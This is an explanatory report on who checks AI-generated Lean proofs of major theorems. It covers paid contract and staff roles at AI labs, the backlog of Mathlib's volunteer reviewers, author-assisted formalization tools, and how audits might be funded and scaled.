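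On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft was written for people to read, and its readers still had to work out whether it was correct. They could determine whether Alpöge's proof was correct within a day. However, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on November 25 that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

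## Who is hired to audit formal proofs

Volunteers did much of the checking on the Riemann proof, and Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat code. Companies and nonprofits pay people to read Lean, mostly to help train AI models or to maintain Mathlib. It is much harder to find jobs whose main purpose is to tell the public whether a finished theorem means what its publisher says.

### Contract work for AI laboratories

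Mercor recruits experts who help AI companies train their models. In late July 2026, it advertised a remote contract role, *Formal Methods (Lean 4) Expert*, at $95 an hour for an unnamed "leading AI lab". The contractor writes hard problems in theorem proving, reviews other contractors' problems, and judges AI models' proofs and formalizations, giving a verdict of accept, revise or reject with a detailed written explanation. Applicants need a strong background in formal verification and practical experience with Lean or a similar proof assistant, but the advertisement lists no degree requirement.

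Alignerr also recruits for AI laboratories and has a higher maximum rate. Its *Applied Formal Methods Researcher (Lean 4)* (February 26, 2026) offers $70 to $150 an hour for 10 to 40 hours a week and requires a master's degree. The main task is to translate written proofs into Lean, especially proofs that automated provers can't yet handle. This takes some of an auditor's skills, such as noticing hidden assumptions, but the contractor writes formalizations rather than judging them.

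*Lean 4 / Mathlib Subject Matter Expert* (Cordova, 2026), a job advertisement posted to the Lean community on January 7, offered $50 to $100 an hour for quality control of AI training data. The expert reviews annotated proofs, sets standards and vets other contributors. The role calls for at least five years' work with "formal proofs or advanced theoretical material". Lean appears in the title but not in the description, so a mathematician who had never used it could apparently qualify. Such a person might judge a written argument well but would probably not know that Mathlib's `HasSum` requires absolute convergence.

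These verdicts go to the laboratory that pays for them. Mercor describes its projects as training and enhancing AI systems. A mathematician who wants to cite a theorem will never see the contractor's explanation. To certify a result, a reviewer has to compare one formal statement with one published claim and publicly report what they read.

The acceptable error rate also differs between the two jobs. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would give about 50 wrong verdicts in a set of 1,000 training examples, which may do little harm. For a single famous theorem, a 1 in 20 chance of a wrong verdict would be far too high, so a second or third person should read the statement.

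The advertisements don't make this difference clear. Mercor wants experts to evaluate proofs and formalizations for "correctness and rigor", which could describe either job. But Lean's kernel checks whether a formal proof is valid, so human reviewers are useful mainly for judging the statement, the definitions and the readability of the code. Mercor doesn't say in the advertisement how much weight each of these should get. Contractors sometimes audit statements that the public relies on, as the mathematicians who wrote and reviewed AutoformBench did for Meta.

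### Staff at companies that build provers

Axiom Math lists openings for members of technical staff and for interns. In June, its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) described a researcher who leads projects, publishes papers and mentors junior colleagues. The role requires knowledge of formal proof systems, but its duties don't include auditing statements. Harmonic's *The future of software is verified* lists nine openings, mostly for research and software engineers.

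The role at Harmonic closest to an auditor is the formal verification engineer, who helps customers turn their requirements into precise properties that Aristotle then tries to prove about their hardware or software (Harmonic, August 2026). This requires similar judgement to a statement audit, since a proof that a program meets the wrong specification is as unhelpful as a proof of the wrong theorem. But the engineer helps write the specification, so an independent check would require someone else. Harmonic has also looked for part-time Lean experts to model quantitative problems for at least seven hours a week.

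In July 2025, Axiomatic AI, a separate company from Axiom, advertised a job closer to proof auditing. The duties in *Applied Researcher in Formal Methods (Lean4)* (Dobrowolska, 2025) included assessing Lean code and "proof integrity", as well as writing libraries, curating data and running benchmarks. The company asked for at least one year of Lean experience. None of these employers uses the title "proof auditor" or a similar one.

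Job titles are limited evidence of who audits formal proofs, because a member of technical staff could spend weeks reading definitions. The material companies publish with their proofs is better evidence, but it lists few human readers. In its August and October releases, for example, OpenAI recorded no human review of the Lean statements.

Benjamin Friedman, writing for Proofs and Prompts, points out that the October papers name only "OpenAI" as their author, which leaves the mathematicians OpenAI hired anonymous. Friedman thinks this was clearly intentional. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone who knew commutative algebra looked at the paper on Lech's conjecture, or ask that person why its Lean code stops at a corollary.

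*Formal Verification Audit Document*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, gives outside readers more help. Claude wrote most of the Lean code for the security properties of VEIL, a protocol from their company, Succinct. The document presents each major definition and theorem with a link to its Lean version, and readers can hover over a term to see its definition. Dalal and colleagues say that the Lean code's match with their paper "must be audited by humans", so the document is preparation for an audit and doesn't report the result of one.

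### Mathlib's reviewers

Formal libraries relied on human review long before language models could write Lean. The Mizar Mathematical Library, which is older than Mathlib, made review mandatory in 2006, according to *Growing Mathlib* (2025). In Mathlib, anyone can comment on a submission, an experienced reviewer can recommend it, and a maintainer gives final approval.

In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counted 60 reviewers in August, including the 28 maintainers. Only about a third of accepted submissions had a reviewer's recommendation before a maintainer approved them.

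Besides checking meaning, these reviewers ask whether a definition is general enough, whether its name follows the library's conventions, and whether Lean's automation can use a lemma in the form given. A faithful submission can therefore still need a lot of work. Mathlib's backlog reflects a shortage of people who can maintain a library, and statement auditing is only part of that work.

The Mathlib Initiative, a program of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, started in September 2025 to shorten the wait. Its job posting *Mathematical Research Engineer*, which closed on September 14, offered $320 to $640 a day to sort submissions, review them, route them to suitable experts and train new reviewers. Applicants had to be active Mathlib contributors and experienced reviewers, have a research-level background in mathematics, preferably a PhD, and work at least one full day a week.

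The advertisement put the backlog at more than 400 submissions in the review queue and at least 1,000 outside it. Mathlib's dashboard (2024) had shown 1,065 open submissions a year earlier, so the total grew by at least 30%. Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, which covers the year from October 2025, mentions only about 300 waiting submissions, with a median wait of about two weeks. Either the queue had shrunk or the roadmap counted it differently. None of these counts is from 2026, so they don't show whether the Initiative reached its goal of answering 90% of submissions within a week by September 2026.

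Reviewing seems to have remained slow. Commelin (2026), in *The Mathlib Initiative*, reported in January that editorial support was in place. Yet the organizers of the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp, held in Stockholm from March 30 to April 2, still described review as the bottleneck and wrote that some contributors waited months before anyone looked at their work. Fourteen people signed up for the four days of lectures and supervised reviewing. Applicants generally needed at least ten accepted contributions to Mathlib.

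Even experienced Lean users have to learn how to review. In *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026*, Hannah and Rida describe what they found difficult. Rida had reviewed submissions for two years but struggled to suggest more than minor style changes. Hannah had never reviewed any and felt insecure about criticizing more experienced people, until a lecturer advised her to be "a curious reviewer" and phrase doubts as questions. The advice would also suit someone auditing a famous company's theorem. Rothgang announced another bootcamp for January 2027, near Bonn.

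The reviewers group has grown slowly, from 49 people in January 2025 (Rothgang, 2025, *Scaling mathlib*) to 60 in August 2026, while the number of maintainers stayed at 28. There were over 500 contributors in autumn 2025, according to the Initiative's roadmap, and Rothgang later counted 770.

AI adds to the reviewers' workload. Rothgang describes people submitting machine-written code that they don't understand, then using a model to answer the reviewers' comments. Rothgang says this code is not good enough for Mathlib. The submitters may mean well, but Rothgang warns that they risk burning out the reviewers. Mathlib now requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and forbids AI-written comments.

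### Authors and their intended meaning

Authors know what their own theorems were supposed to mean without a specialist's help, and *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that uses this knowledge. The tool splits a paper into its definitions and results, checks each one in ordinary language, proposes repairs, and only then writes the Lean statements and proofs. It runs mainly on GPT-6.1 Sol, with Claude checking some of the work. The tool asks the author when a statement has more than one sensible reading and the context doesn't settle which is meant. It also needs the author's approval for any repair that would substantially change a main result.

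The creators' own paper on treatment effects under extreme conditions shows why. A central formula in it estimates the average effect of a treatment when a random shock is very large, scaled by the size of the shock. The tool found this counterexample:

1. The shock W exceeds any number w ≥ 1 with probability 1/w³. Half of the people, chosen at random, receive the treatment.
2. The treatment's effect on the people who receive it is W. On the others, the effect would have been T(W) = (1 − 1/W³)^(−1/3).
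3. W and T(W) have the same distribution, because 1/W³ and 1 − 1/W³ are both uniform between 0 and 1. The two groups therefore look alike overall, as the paper's assumptions require.
4. When W is large, however, T(W) is close to 1. In extreme conditions, only the treated half would have a large effect.

For shocks above a high threshold t, the average of W/t is 3/2. The paper's formula uses treated people's outcomes and so gives 3/2 for everyone. The true average is 3/4, because the effect on the other half of people is negligible compared with t.

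One could repair such a result by giving up the formula, restricting it to treated people or adding an assumption that excludes the example. The tool proposed keeping the formula and adding conditions, and the authors accepted. The main condition is that, among people with the same shock and background characteristics, those who receive the treatment and those who don't have the same average potential outcomes. A Lean expert could have confirmed that the repaired theorem was true, but would not have known whether it was the theorem the authors wanted.

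Five of the seven results in that paper did not hold as printed. The tool also spelled out 94 readings that the paper left implicit, such as that one inequality holds for both treatments and at every distance from the origin. Four other questions needed an answer from the authors, including whether a constant may depend on the sample size. In a second paper, 15 of 29 results needed some revision, and in a third, all 12 results passed as printed.

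The tool can also run without pausing, following its own recommendations, which the author can approve or reject afterwards. Its creators advise this only for a first pass, since the tool may choose a meaning the author did not intend.

This evidence is promising, but it comes from three papers by the tool's creators, and nobody measured how often the tool adopted a wrong reading without asking. Authors also aren't neutral, since they may prefer a repair that saves the main result, or see in the Lean code what they meant to write. Anyone relying on the Lean proof also has to read the revised paper, because it proves the repaired theorems, not the original ones.

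*EconCSLib* (2026) describes a similar division of work for research in economics and computation. OpenAI's Codex writes the Lean code and prepares a small set of files for a person to audit, including an interface file with the paper's main results, a diagram of how the results depend on each other and a validation report. The user then checks whether these match the paper and whether any unproved assumptions remain. Corrections go into a permanent instruction file so later agents don't repeat the mistakes.

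### Teaching mathematicians to read Lean

*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (November 20, 2026), explains to mathematicians how to formalize their own papers with AI. It gives prompts for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on itself and Mathlib. Models can now write the proofs, so the guide concentrates on reading the statements, which takes much less time to learn than writing proofs.

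The three mathematicians trained their research community with a game. They asked a model to state a known theorem in Lean twice, once using Mathlib's version and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error. The guide's first example of a Lean statement, the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means, would make a good round:

```
theorem version_one (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
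    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by sorry

theorem version_two (a b : ℕ) :
    Nat.sqrt (a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by sorry
```

The first version is faithful. The second covers only whole numbers and rounds both sides down, so for a = 1 and b = 2 it states that 1 ≤ 1 instead of √2 ≤ 1.5. Both versions are true, so Lean would accept a proof of either, and a player can find the difference only by reading them.

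The game is good practice because it gives immediate feedback. But a player knows that one version is wrong, while an auditor usually expects the statement to be right and may read it less carefully. Training on short statements also doesn't prepare anyone to audit 5,600 lines of definitions. The guide is for authors checking results they care about, and they would need much more preparation to audit work in other people's fields.

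### What the postings show about demand

Laboratories are clearly willing to pay people who can read Lean. The pay for review and translation compares as follows:

| Posting | Date | Pay | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Late July 2026 | $95 an hour | Training data and evaluation of models |
| Alignerr | February 26, 2026 | $70–150 an hour | New formalizations for AI research |
| Cordova | January 7, 2026 | $50–100 an hour | Quality control of training data |
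| Mathlib Initiative | Deadline September 14, 2025 | $320–640 a day | Review of submissions to Mathlib |

The Mathlib Initiative's rate comes to $40 to $80 an hour, assuming an eight-hour day. This is less than Mercor pays, although the Initiative requires much more specific experience. Jobs building provers can pay more than either. Harmonic's *Research Engineer, Technical Lead* position offers $225,000 to $450,000 a year. That job involves leading research, so the comparison is rough, but a Lean expert choosing by salary would have little reason to become a reviewer.

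The number of advertisements is a poor guide to whether demand is growing. OpenTrain AI's *Formal Methods (Lean 4) Expert* (2026), dated July 25, has the same title, pay and three verdicts as Mercor's advertisement but names OpenTrain as the hiring company. Alignerr's *Mathematical Formalization Specialist* appeared in December 2025 with nearly the same text as the February role. The same work also appears in Alignerr's *Formal Verification Scientist (Lean 4 & Mathlib)*, on another job board under the same title, and as a "Lean 4 Proof Engineer" position at Alignerr. These seven advertisements may represent only two vacancies.

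Counting advertisements can also underestimate demand, because one may recruit dozens of contractors. The advertisements omit how many people the companies hired, how many hours they received and how long the work lasted. Mercor warns that a project may end early. Between December and February, the bottom of Alignerr's pay range rose from $50 to $70 while the top stayed at $150, but two advertisements are not enough to establish a trend.

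The growing amount of Lean code is better evidence that there is more to audit, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for the audits. Auditing OpenAI's October release would take an estimated 580 working days, which would cost about $440,000 at Mercor's rate. That is not much for a company of OpenAI's size, so the lack of a published audit is hard to explain by cost alone.

Finding the people would be harder. If Mathlib's 60 reviewers divided the same work among themselves, each would need nearly ten days, assuming they know all the fields involved. The 770 contributors are a larger pool, but some have contributed little, and some people who read Lean well have never contributed to Mathlib. A particular audit needs people who know both Lean and the subject of the theorem, and none of these figures measures how many there are.

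### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

Different groups pay for each kind of review. AI laboratories pay for training data, and donors pay for much of the work on Mathlib. According to the *Zulip Chat Archive*, gifts from the financier Alex Gerko initially funded the Mathlib Initiative. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and the Initiative funded the Stockholm bootcamp. Universities contribute indirectly, since 21 of the 28 maintainers on Mathlib's public list have academic positions or are PhD students. Authors who check their own papers use their own time and, as Taylor notes, need a subscription to a leading AI model.

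If a company pays for an audit of its own theorem, it can choose a lenient auditor, limit what the auditor sees or keep an unfavorable verdict to itself. An auditor who hopes for more work also has a reason to give a favorable verdict. Public Lean code reduces these risks, because anyone can compile it and compare the formal statement with the paper. But if only a few people understand the subject, a second opinion may take a long time, and several of those people may already work for the company or its competitors.

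Some of the experts already work for the companies. One Mathlib maintainer is Formalization Lead at Harmonic, and another works on Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team. Three work for the Lean FRO and at least five for the Mathlib Initiative. This isn't improper, and companies that employ maintainers probably produce better Lean code. But readers should know where an auditor works, and they can't learn that from an anonymous audit.

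Mathlib's arrangement is a partial model for funding audits of AI proofs. The Initiative pays people to review, but the maintainers as a group still decide whether to accept a submission. Similarly, companies could pay into an audit fund, and mathematicians outside those companies could choose the auditors. The auditors would need to publish their verdicts under their own names and list the definitions they had read.

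DeMillo and Lipton argue that posting a result differs from submitting it to the community for examination. This suggests that a company that wants mathematicians to treat its theorem as established should arrange an audit rather than wait for volunteers. Until more companies do so, outside mathematicians' incentive to audit proofs will have to come largely from their universities.

Academic hiring has mostly rewarded new theorems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that departments also give credit for formalization work and for maintaining shared projects. It also recommends that subject experts guide the construction of formal libraries, and stresses that authors remain responsible for their papers' claims, whatever formal or AI-based checks they have used. It will take some years to see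 whether hiring committees follow these recommendations.

### Will better tools shrink the work?

Better tools already do much of the checking that once required an expert. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO aims to make independent checking "a routine part of every Lean user's workflow". Lean Pool, a collection of formalizations outside Mathlib's scope, does without Mathlib's strict human review, as does Tau Ceti. To grow faster, Lean Pool instead uses automatic style checks and a language model's judgement.

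In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) introduced a registry that applies this approach to announced theorems. Each submission has a short challenge file, a proof and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks that the proof matches the challenge file, and a language model checks that the challenge file appears to match the description. The language model's check is cheap enough to run on every submission and should catch obvious mismatches, such as a corollary presented as the main theorem.

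Tao stresses that the two checks fall well short of human peer review, and he strongly recommends that a person review any submission an AI agent has helped prepare. He is more cautious than Rothgang, whose slides describe the registry's entries as "robustly audited". The model's verdict concerns the description that came with the code, so an auditor still has to compare that description with the paper. The tests on research projects also showed that language models miss some unfaithful formalizations.

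Larger libraries may reduce human work more than better judges do. Once Mathlib has a reviewed definition of the cycle class map, someone auditing the Hodge conjecture won't have to read a new one, just as auditors of the Riemann hypothesis could rely on Mathlib's zeta function.

But a shorter audit for each theorem doesn't necessarily mean less work in total. Suppose that larger libraries reduce the number of new definitions per theorem from 20 to 5, while AI systems produce ten times as many theorems. Auditors would then have two and a half times as many definitions to read. They could sensibly leave most minor theorems unaudited until somebody wanted to use them, but important results would still need to be read.

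Someone also has to review the definitions that go into the library. This is a much better use of an expert's time than rechecking the same concept in every new project, because one review can serve hundreds of later theorems. It also moves more of the work to Mathlib, where in August 2026 the same 28 people still had to approve every definition.
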